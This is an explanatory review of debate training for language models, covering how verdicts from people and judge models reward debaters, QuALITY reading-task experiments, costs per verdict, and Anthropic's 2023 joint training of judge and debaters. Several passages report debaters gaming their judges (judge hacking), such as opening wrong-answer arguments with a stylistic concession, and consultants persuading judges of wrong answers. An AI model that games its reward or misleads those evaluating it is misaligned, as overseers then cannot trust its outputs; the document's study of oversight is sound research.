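# How Many Judgments Debate Training Needs: The Experiments with Language Models

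## What debate training is and which judgments it uses

Debate training is a method of training language models in which two copies of a model argue over a question and a judge picks the winner. The verdict is used as the reward, so training makes arguments like the winning one more likely and arguments like the losing one less likely. The judge can be a person or another model, often one weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. Experiments that train language models this way date from about 2023.

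The proposal builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. RLHF needs people who can recognise a good output. People can judge a simulated robot's backflip even if they could not steer the robot through one, but they may not be able to judge a proof thousands of pages long or an answer with one subtle flaw. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the criticism would need checking too.

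Irving and colleagues turned this regress into a game. Both copies see the question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one copy's gain is the other's loss. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post for general readers, gives the example of choosing a holiday. One copy answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in one line of argument, rather than survey every possible holiday.

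Debate training depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the best way to win is to be honest. They support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory and treat whether it holds for real judges as an empirical question. After training, the model can skip the debate and give users the answer it would have opened with, so verdicts are needed only during training.

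### A reading task and one training step

To test this, experimenters need questions whose answers they know but the judge cannot work out alone. Many have used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 four-choice questions about English texts of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question writers read each text in full. Other people then had only 45 seconds to search the text and answer each question, and the questions that most of them got wrong make up the hard half of the dataset.

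For debate, researchers usually keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They show the text to the debaters but not the judge, who sees only the arguments and whatever the debaters quote. Software marks which quotations match the text. In this hidden-text task, the debaters know more than the judge. Researchers use it as a substitute for the case that matters, where the debaters think better than the judge. The substitute favors debate in at least one way, because verified quotations give the judge certain evidence that many hard questions don't offer.

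Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, gives pseudo-code for training on this task. One step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a question with two answers, A and B.
2. It prompts the same debater model twice and samples one argument for A and one for B.
3. A judge model reads the question, the answers and both arguments, and produces a score (a logit) for each of the replies "A" and "B". Call these $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$.
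4. The argument for A earns the reward $\ell_A - \ell_B$, and the argument for B earns $\ell_B - \ell_A$.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the debater's weights so that the argument with the positive reward becomes more probable and the other less so.

Suppose the arguments for A and B score 2.0 and 0.5. The judge gives A a probability of about 82%, and the arguments receive rewards of +1.5 and −1.5. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if B was correct, the step reinforced a misleading argument. Such steps are in the minority only because the judge is right more often than wrong.

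Some later experiments drop the fixed pair of answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one such version at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of the model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the other criticises it, and a judge model decides whether the solution is correct. The judge model votes eight times. If six votes go to the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

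### Three kinds of label

These experiments use three kinds of judgment, some of which take far more resources than others, but descriptions of the experiments often use "labels" or "supervision" without specifying which kind. An answer-key label is the known correct answer to a question. A human verdict is one person's decision on one transcript. A model verdict is one decision by a judge model, which takes computation but no human time. Each kind can be used to train the judge, reward the debaters, or measure how well the whole process worked.

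The 2018 paper's experiment already used answer-key labels to train the judge. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as judge. Irving and colleagues had trained the classifier beforehand on labelled digits and then held it fixed. They warned that training the judge together with the debaters would make a particularly bad test of debate, since someone would have to know the truth during the game. Radhakrishnan's design does train the two together. On a random share of questions, the program also trains the judge to give the correct letter.

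In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained their judge model on human verdicts from two earlier studies.

| Experiment | What trained the judge | What rewarded the debaters | What measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digit game | Answer-key labels | No training; the players searched for moves that won over the judge | Answer key |
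| Radhakrishnan, joint training | Answer-key labels | Model verdicts | Answer key |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Human verdicts | Model verdicts | Answer key |
| Kenton and colleagues | Nothing beyond the judge model's general training | Model verdicts | Answer key |

Arnesen and colleagues describe their method as needing no ground-truth supervision, which is true of the debaters' rewards. But it also needed human verdicts from two sources, and an answer key influenced some of those verdicts. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed their judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could improve. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, selected judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained themselves, so that the selection would not rely on the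 correct answers.

An experiment that trains its judge on an answer key also uses human judgment, which people supplied earlier and on a different task. QuALITY's answer key, for example, is a majority vote among the question's writer and three to five people who read the whole text. Pang and colleagues put the cost at $9.10 a question.

### Why a model usually does the judging

Reinforcement learning uses many verdicts. Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, ran 512 debates at each training step, so a run of a hundred steps takes about 51,000 verdicts. People would need about 8,500 hours to judge that many debates at ten minutes each. Wells and colleagues estimate that a run of this length with a judge model costs around $250, including the debaters.

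Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described the difficulty as one of sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. Self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself, had produced very strong players of Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft, games in which a program scores every match. In debate as first proposed, a person judges instead. This sharply reduces the amount of training data, so the model has to learn much more from each example. Hubinger suggested training a model to predict how people judge and then training the debaters against its predictions, but cautioned that this could bring safety problems of its own.

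Irving and colleagues had suggested the same thing two years earlier. They argued that if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, the predictor can be less capable than the debaters and can learn from less data. Researchers can check the predictor by giving the same debate to a person and comparing the verdicts. In its post, OpenAI also hoped that learning what people want might take fewer examples than learning to do the task well. If so, a modest number of human verdicts could supervise any amount of debating.

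A predictor learns from arguments that people have already judged, but it then has to judge new arguments from debaters whose training has changed them to win its approval. If the predictor has a weakness that the first few thousand transcripts never exposed, training the debaters is a good way to find it. The debaters may then learn to win by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. Fresh human verdicts on the new arguments would help, but the predictor was introduced to avoid that expense. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) calls human labels expensive and machine labels brittle. The two kinds of verdict are also not interchangeable if the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds generally.

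Researchers have not settled how many verdicts should still come from people. Wells and colleagues imagine developers tuning the judge model on a necessarily small set of transcripts that people have judged. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares its title with the Google DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton would leave the verdicts to models and have people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules. They think it hopeless to get quick human verdicts on an AI agent's attempt at a long task, which can run to millions of tokens.

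### Baselines and scores

A judge who does well after a debate might have done as well after hearing only one side. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The expert has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where one model talks to a person who cannot tell whether it is honest.

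Consultancy differs from debate in two ways, because the judge hears only one side and nobody rebuts it. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments for both answers, each written without seeing the other. If debate still does better than double consultancy, the advantage should come from rebuttal. Radhakrishnan's debates are a borderline case by this standard, because the two debaters never saw each other's arguments. Wells and colleagues use "consultancy" more loosely, for a model that proposes its own answer to the judge and faces no critic.

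The simplest score for a debater is its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its side. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have each pair of debaters swap sides and average the two results. To compare many debaters they convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

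$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

Because neither score uses an answer key, both work on questions nobody can answer, but neither measures whether an answer is true. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) includes a case in which a model without a critic persuades the judge more often as its answers get worse.

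That case used best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A model writes N arguments or answers, and a judge model keeps the one it rates highest. Raising N is an easy way to imitate stronger training, and Khan and colleagues used it to produce debaters of many different strengths. Wells and colleagues point out that the imitation is limited, because sampling can only produce what the model already had some real chance of writing, while reinforcement learning can, over many updates, reach behaviour that was almost impossible at the start.

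### Two measures of success

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's decision matches the answer key. Researchers usually measure it in self-play, since a debate between unequal opponents partly measures which is stronger. Proposer accuracy is the share of a trained model's own answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's decision. It applies only when the model chooses its answer. In the two-answer reading task, the experimenters assign the sides, so studies of that kind report only judge accuracy.

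A judge can be inaccurate and still train a proposer well. For example, suppose a proposer facing a fierce critic gets 60% of its problems right, and the judge accepts 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge's decisions match the answer key only half the time, no better than chance. Yet a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct solutions. Wells and colleagues saw something similar, with proposer accuracy rising while the judge rejected more and more correct answers. Conversely, a judge that is right 90% of the time can ruin a proposer that learns to produce the kind of wrong solutions the judge accepts.

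Proposer accuracy matters more if people plan to keep only the first answer and discard the rest of the debate, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton do, while judge accuracy matters more if people will read the debates to decide something. A drop in judge accuracy is also a warning during training, because a reward that no longer tracks the truth may not keep improving the proposer for long.

Three questions therefore apply to any experiment with trained or optimised debaters. How did accuracy change as the debaters got better at winning, and which kind of accuracy was measured? Did accuracy keep improving as the training data grew? How many human judgments did the experimenters use, including those that went into the judge and the answer key?

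## People as judges: accuracy and time per verdict

The first experiments with people as judges of such debates found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people to read QuALITY texts in full and write one convincing explanation for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text saw both explanations and chose an answer. The explanations didn't make them more accurate. A debate normally includes replies, so the group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

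If that held generally, human judges would provide little signal for debate training, because a verdict that doesn't depend on the debate cannot reward good debating.

### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues got a different result in 2023 with a different set-up. Their 19 participants, all at New York University, included 12 undergraduates from its debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, which the judge could not read. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations. The judge then asked questions or demanded evidence, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or asked for another round.

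Another round cost the judge points. The score for a debate was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who was 90% sure would gain by continuing if one more round justified 92%. The points only decided places on a leaderboard, and the judges' hourly pay did not depend on them.

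Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and contained 68% as much text. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges can't simply have pieced the story together from quotations.

The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not well controlled. The group began collecting consultancies in June, four months after the first debates, and by then the mix of participants had changed. An analysis that adjusted for who was judging gave p = 0.0487.

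The errors suggest why an opponent helps. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A debater can't hide a passage like this, because the opponent can quote it. Debate judges more often went wrong by stopping early. A quarter of their mistakes came after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round was tiring in itself, which their penalty of 0.05 didn't account for. Judges who want to save effort may therefore stop sooner and give less accurate verdicts.

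The same judges also judged GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available. Debate had no advantage here, as judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges of GPT-4 debates averaged −1.20 under the scoring rule, worse than the −1 they would have scored by declaring 50% at the start and stopping.

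Michael and colleagues argue from the two sets of results together that debate should get better and consultancy worse as debaters become more skilled. This was more of a hypothesis than a trend, because the results covered only two levels of skill, one human and one machine.

They also offered three reasons why their judges benefited when those of Parrish and colleagues had not:

- The earlier judges could search the text for 90 seconds and may have trusted their own skimming over the arguments.
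- The earlier debaters faced at most one rebuttal, so they had less reason to avoid claims they couldn't defend.
- The earlier judges could not ask questions.

Khan and colleagues later found the same accuracy whether or not human judges could question the debaters, which counts against the last reason. I would guess that the hidden text mattered most, but neither group ran the same debates with and without giving judges a short look at the story.

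### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models, which let them vary skill in finer steps. They built 20 debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some submitted the first argument they wrote. Others used best-of-N sampling, with N as high as 32, or revised a draft after another model criticised it.

For best-of-N, GPT-4-Turbo acted as a judge without access to the story. It read each candidate argument next to a stock reply from the opponent, and the program kept the candidate for which the judge's confidence in the debater's answer was highest. This selected for persuasiveness and did not use the answer key.

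The 20 debaters then received Elo ratings from a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Next, each debated a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo. One possible explanation is that debaters in the tournament won more often when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In consultancy, similar selection for persuasiveness lowered judge accuracy, and the more persuasive consultants improved most at defending wrong answers.

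This was much better evidence than the comparison of people with GPT-4, but the same model both selected the arguments and judged them. The trend also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, but it was weaker when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments and GPT-4-Turbo judged them. For GPT-4-Turbo debaters, skill levelled off at around N = 16.

Much of the judge's accuracy depended on verified quotations. It fell when debaters could argue but not quote, and it was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. In this task, the judge may have benefited more from the debaters' choice of evidence than from their reasoning. Khan and colleagues had earlier tried debates without a hidden text on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate beat the simpler methods on only one.

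In the main test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo as the judge scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

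People, like model judges, were less accurate with weaker debaters. But they were almost equally accurate with the two weaker debaters in this test, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. Khan and colleagues took this as a sign that people and models find different things persuasive.

### What fixed the price of a verdict

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human verdicts in more than 1,000 hours of judging, and paid $35 an hour. That comes to a little over nine minutes and about $5.40 per verdict. These averages are rough, partly because 480 of the verdicts came from people who had no transcript to read.

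The length of the transcript accounted for much of the time each verdict took. Every debate and consultancy ran for three rounds and at most 900 words, which takes perhaps four minutes to read. Judges also had to give a probability and write an explanation of their choice. In the interactive version, they waited another 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. The questions they asked did not improve accuracy, so the fixed transcript was the better choice because it took less time.

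In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge decided when to end the debate. Two other people also had to spend time reading the story and writing the arguments. When models write the arguments, the judge is the only person a debate needs. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, including those with GPT-4, and took nearly a year to get from the first pilots to the final results.

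The hourly rate for judging does not include the preparation. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them for a week on 24 easier questions with the answers shown, and spent another week selecting the 21 they kept. The human verdicts therefore relied on answer-key labels, though only in training. Questions were also scarce, because a person who has judged one question about a story knows something about the next. Each story could appear only once, which left 200 usable questions for all of the human experiments.

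Filtering or pooling verdicts after they are collected can improve accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Pooling up to six verdicts on the same question raised accuracy to between 95% and 98% and cost roughly $32 per question. Each judge had read a different debate on that question, so it is unclear whether pooling corrected for judges' mistakes or for weak debating.

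### Debates without a hidden text

The experiments up to 2024 relied heavily on the hidden story and its verified quotations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro and colleagues used neither. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on 100 subjects in ten areas of science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, using up to 100 words per turn. The judges were members of the public recruited online, who agreed not to look anything up. Each judge chose a statement, read one debate or consultancy, and chose again.

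The study collected 507 human decisions across five conditions. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who had a consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.25% to 48.75%, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The debate group started below chance, so some of its gain could be a return to the average. But the changes of mind suggest that debate also moved people selectively towards the truth. About 35% of the people who started out wrong switched to the right answer after a debate, while only about 11% of those who started out right switched away from it. After a consultancy, the two shares were about equal, at 41% and 44%.

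A score of 57.6% is still low, and the gap between it and the 48.75% after consultancy could easily be chance with groups of this size. Two other groups read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was statistically significant.

One way to compare verdicts of different accuracy is to ask how much information each gives about which of two equally likely answers is correct. If the judge is right with probability $p$ whichever answer is true, a verdict carries

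$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A label that is always right carries one bit, and a coin toss carries none.

| Experiment | Debaters | Accuracy without arguments | After consultancy | After debate | Bits per debate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% | 0.24 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 60% | 78% | 88% | 0.47 |
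| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% | 0.02 |

By this measure, debate's ten-point accuracy advantage over consultancy in the study by Khan and colleagues roughly doubles the information in a verdict, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits. The figure for Carro and colleagues is very uncertain, because with 92 people the true accuracy could plausibly be from just under 50% to the high sixties. But even at 68%, a verdict would carry only about 0.1 bits. The time per verdict therefore means little unless the task is specified. Nine minutes of a trained judge's time produced an informative verdict when the debaters could quote from a story, but might produce a far less informative one when the judge has to take their facts on trust.

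### Replacing people with models

Model verdicts cost far less than human ones. At $5.40 each, human verdicts for a training run like that of Wells and colleagues would cost about $275,000, compared with about $250 for the whole run with a judge model.

It is harder to say whether model verdicts are good enough. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models released in 2024 and 2025, with inconsistent effects. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this was not quite statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed.

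Most of these models were still far more accurate than the people, even after a debate had made them worse. They probably knew many of the facts from their training. For questions like these, a developer who only wanted correct labels would do better to ask GPT-5.2 than a member of the public. But debate training is meant for questions where the judge doesn't know the answer, so the debate has to move the judge towards the truth, and it didn't do this reliably when the models were judging.

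Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why GPT-4-Turbo, which started near chance, gained so much from debates about a hidden story. They also tried to create ignorance by instructing models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Under that instruction, debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These results are difficult to interpret because the models were also told to change their view if the arguments were good enough. A model that stuck to its false belief may just have been following the instruction to hold it.

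Developers can't count on making up for weaker verdicts by collecting more of them, because repeated votes cancel out random errors but not errors that the votes share. Khan and colleagues gained about four percentage points in accuracy by taking a majority of three votes from GPT-4-Turbo, and further votes added nothing. Carro and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they enlarged panels of models from three to seven.

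Khan and colleagues documented several such shared errors. Their model judges favored longer arguments, sometimes reversed a verdict when the two answers swapped places, and at first gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. They reduced these problems by limiting word counts, judging every debate in both orders, and writing more explicit instructions. These fixes were enough for debaters that had not been trained against the judge, but training could still lead to judge hacking through the remaining errors.

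Human transcripts can also be used to improve the judge model, as Arnesen and colleagues later did on a larger scale. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the debates collected by Michael and colleagues. Training it to output the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. The improvement thus came from labeling human debates with the correct answers, which is possible only where somebody already knows them.

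## Anthropic, 2023: training debaters and judge together on an answer key

Radhakrishnan had already tried something similar at Anthropic, using more questions and training the debaters too. In the experiments behind the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a judge model learned from correct answers while reinforcement learning trained the debaters to persuade it. The training used no human verdicts on debates.

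All the models were versions of Claude 2, Anthropic's leading model at the time. Claude 2 is far behind the models of 2026, so the accuracies are now of historical interest, but the question of what produced them still applies to any experiment that trains its judge.

The joint training followed a plan that Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham had drafted for Anthropic and New York University. The judge would practise on questions with known answers while the debaters practised against it. Judge and debaters were supposed to develop the rules of argument through training instead of being given them. The practice questions had the drawback Irving and colleagues had pointed out, that someone has to know the truth during the game. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2023) described the hope that a judge with enough practice on checkable subjects would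 also judge well on much harder ones, and called this a big open question.

### Questions and arguments

Radhakrishnan used the hidden-text task with two answers per question. The training set had 1,586 questions, and the validation set had another 500, picked at random. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. Longer debates had gone poorly in earlier attempts at Anthropic because the models ignored their opponents' arguments and lost coherence over several rounds. Writing a single argument was easier for them, and they could still try to answer objections they expected.

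Debaters could quote as much of the text as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training. The judge was told to trust only quotations that the software had verified, but the software could reject a quotation over a harmless slip. One published debate asked where a character called Dan had taken another called Blote. The correct answer was a prison, and the debater defending it quoted the passage in which their vehicle passes through a barred door. That quotation failed the check, while all the quotations for the wrong answer passed. A judge that followed its instructions would have had to ignore the best evidence in the debate, even though the arguments came from the strongest debater in the experiment.

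The validation questions were probably about texts that also appeared in training. The training and validation sets together contain 2,086 questions, the same number as the development portion of QuALITY, which covers 115 texts, as Pang and colleagues report. If the questions came from there and the random split ignored which text they belonged to, a typical validation question shared its text with about 14 training questions. The judge was never given a whole text, but its training included quotations from these texts alongside the correct answers. Some of its improvement could therefore come from learning more about the texts.

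### How the answer key reached the debaters

The debaters' reward was the difference in logits described earlier. For the side defending A, it equals the log of the judge's odds on A:

$$d = \ell_A - \ell_B = \log\frac{p_A}{p_B},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities the judge gives to the two answers. Moving the judge from 50% to 90% confidence earns a debater 2.2, and moving it from 90% to 99% earns another 2.4, so there is still plenty to gain after an argument has won. Radhakrishnan at first added a second reward from a model that scored each argument separately, but found that the debaters learned much the same without it.

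On a random share of the questions, supervised learning also adjusted the judge's weights to make the correct letter more probable. When A is correct, the standard loss for this is

$$-\log p_A = \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right),$$

which falls as $d$ rises. But $d$ is also the reward for defending A. The answer key never appears in the debaters' reward, yet each label that the judge learns from tends to raise the reward for the honest side and lower it for the dishonest one. The debaters were learning from the answer key at one remove.

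The share of questions used to train the judge is a setting in the pseudo-code, so the judge learned from at most 1,586 different labels. At the $9.10 per question that Pang and colleagues reported, that many labels would cost about $14,400, enough to buy about 2,700 human verdicts at the rate Khan and colleagues paid.

In a reply to a reader, Radhakrishnan described earlier runs that trained only the debaters. The debaters learned stylistic tricks that worked on the judge, such as opening the case for a wrong answer by conceding that the other choice might look correct at first glance. This mild judge hacking stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too. But that training used answer-key labels, so developers would need another solution for questions without an answer key.

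### The judge improved

To find out whether the judge was just learning to guess from the wording of questions and answers, Radhakrishnan trained a second judge on the same questions and labels but showed it no arguments. The results on the validation questions were:

| Training step | Accuracy with both arguments | Accuracy without arguments | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 |
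| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 |

The judge without arguments learned nothing that carried over to the validation questions. This is good evidence that the other judge needed the arguments to improve.

Accuracy improved by 4.6 points, or about 23 questions out of 500. The table has no error bars. An accuracy of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, although comparing judges on the same questions should be more precise. Accuracy was still rising at step 50, so the run doesn't show how much higher it would have gone with more training or more labels.

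Before any training, the judge scored a surprisingly high 67% without arguments, and the debates added only about six points. In the later study by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% without arguments, but that study used only hard questions on which every careful reader had agreed. If Radhakrishnan's questions were the whole development portion of QuALITY, about half came from its easier part.

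The debaters' Elo ratings also rose with reinforcement learning and with best-of-N sampling, and the two gains added up. Bowman put the improvement at about 100 points. The rise with N is weak evidence that the debaters improved, because the judge that picked the best of the N arguments also decided who won. Radhakrishnan agreed that this result was mainly a sanity check. But he also read roughly 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought that training had made the debaters better at finding evidence for their side.

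### Stronger debaters did not clearly help

In the accuracy table, each figure for the judge with arguments is an average over all debaters, from untrained to fully trained, each facing an equally strong opponent. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% is therefore a difference between judges, and it doesn't show whether better debaters affected accuracy.

To test that, Radhakrishnan plotted the accuracy of each version of the judge separately against the debaters' Elo. He hoped accuracy would rise with Elo, perhaps fastest for the judge with the most training, but the plots showed no strong effect.

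This was the more important test of debate. Irving and colleagues claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, better debaters should make a judge more accurate even when the judge is not learning. But if accuracy rises only when the judge receives more correct answers, the method is ordinary supervised learning with debates as the input, and the number of available answers limits it.

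Later papers summarise the experiment in opposite ways because they refer to different comparisons. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, write that it made judges more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues write that it did not show a significant increase in judge accuracy.

The debaters' skill did affect the verdicts. When one debater was much stronger than the other, the judge was considerably less likely to be right if the stronger one was defending the wrong answer. The judge from step 50 was less affected by this than earlier versions were. In debates between equals, though, the honest side seems to have gained about as much from training as the dishonest side, so the gains cancelled out.

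### What the labels can explain

The judge's training labels are the most likely explanation for the 4.6 points. But the debaters were improving while the judge trained, and their better arguments may have made each label more useful. Separating the two effects would require a second judge, trained on the same labels but with arguments from untrained debaters. A judge trained only on the quotations would also have been a useful comparison, because the judge without arguments was given none of the text.

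It is also unclear what the judge learned. The debaters' "at first glance" opening appeared in arguments for wrong answers, so a judge with access to correct answers could learn to treat it as a sign of a wrong answer. This would raise the judge's accuracy against these debaters without making it better at weighing evidence. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a similar problem in one version of their experiment, where honest and dishonest solutions seemed to develop different styles.

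Their main experiment, at OpenAI, came closer to showing whether better opponents make labels more useful. A large model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, some honest and some deliberately wrong but convincing, and a small verifier learned from known answers to tell the two apart. In each round, the group restarted the verifier from the same initial model and gave it the same amount of training, but replaced some of the solutions with newer ones, so later verifiers learned from better attempts to fool them. Fresh attackers generally needed more training steps to fool these later verifiers. That supports the idea that better opponents can help a judge learn more from its labels. It doesn't show that training needs fewer labels, because the group had over 100,000 problems with answers and also used those answers in the solution writer's reward.

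Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Cues*, ran a comparison that Radhakrishnan's experiment lacked by training models with and without debates. The models learned to recognise scam videos from 5,290 labelled examples. One small model was right 82.3% of the time before training, 92.7% after training on the labels alone, and 93.4% after training on labels and debates. Debate accounted for 0.7 of the 11.1 points gained, or about nine of the 1,324 test videos. With a second base model it added 1.5 points. Debate made more difference when the researchers showed the first model a misleading argument for the wrong label, which overturned 12.9% of the correct decisions by the version trained only on labels, but 2.2% of those by the version also trained on debates.

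The comparison may understate what debate could add in a hidden-text task, because these judges could see the video evidence. The debaters also learned by imitating arguments written by another model, not by trying to win. Still, the comparison gives reason not to credit debate with all of a judge's improvement.

Both later groups also avoided a weakness in the 2023 design, which trained the judge and debaters on the same questions. A judge that has memorised an answer will reward the honest side however bad its argument is, so the debaters gain less from arguing well. Kirchner and colleagues trained the solution writer and the verifier on separate halves of the problems. Wang and colleagues split the videos in two, trained a debater on each half, and used it to write the debates for the other half.

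None of this would show whether debate reduced the number of labels needed in 2023. The natural test is to compare debate with a model that reads the text itself and trains on the same 1,586 answers. Radhakrishnan did not aim to match a judge with access to the text, and thought a judge was unlikely to do so without training.

### Weak models or a weak test?

Radhakrishnan thought the flat relation between debater skill and accuracy probably reflected the limits of the models, and didn't count it as strong evidence against debate. The published debates make this believable. In one, the strongest debater had the correct answer but used the same quotation as evidence of two different moments in the story. A year later, in a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael similarly said that models "aren't really that great at judging and debating".

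The test may also have been too weak to detect a trend. All the debaters came from the same base model, and Khan and colleagues, including Radhakrishnan, later found that the choice of base model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness. They found a positive trend using debaters built on several base models. The debaters in the 2023 experiment had a narrower range of skill, which would make a small trend hard to see. Each side also made only one argument, so even a strong honest debater had to guess which lie to refute.

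The result did not hold for all debate training. Arnesen and colleagues later found a small gain in accuracy with a fixed judge.

### Freezing the judge

Radhakrishnan proposed a better test. Researchers would first train debaters and judge together on a range of tasks with known answers, as before. They would then move to a new task, freeze the judge, and train only the debaters, preferably in a separate copy from the one that had learned the earlier tasks. They would use the new task's answer key only to measure the result.

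Any improvement during this second stage could come only from the debaters, because the judge would no longer be learning. The test would also show whether labels from one subject can support supervision in another, which joint training on a single task cannot show. If accuracy rose, developers could collect labels for the judge once and reuse it on every later task. If the debaters instead found new stylistic tricks, the frozen judge could not adapt to them.

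Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, later tried a different way of passing on labels. They trained a weak model on correct answers, with a strong model's debates as context, and then trained the strong model on labels the weak model produced.

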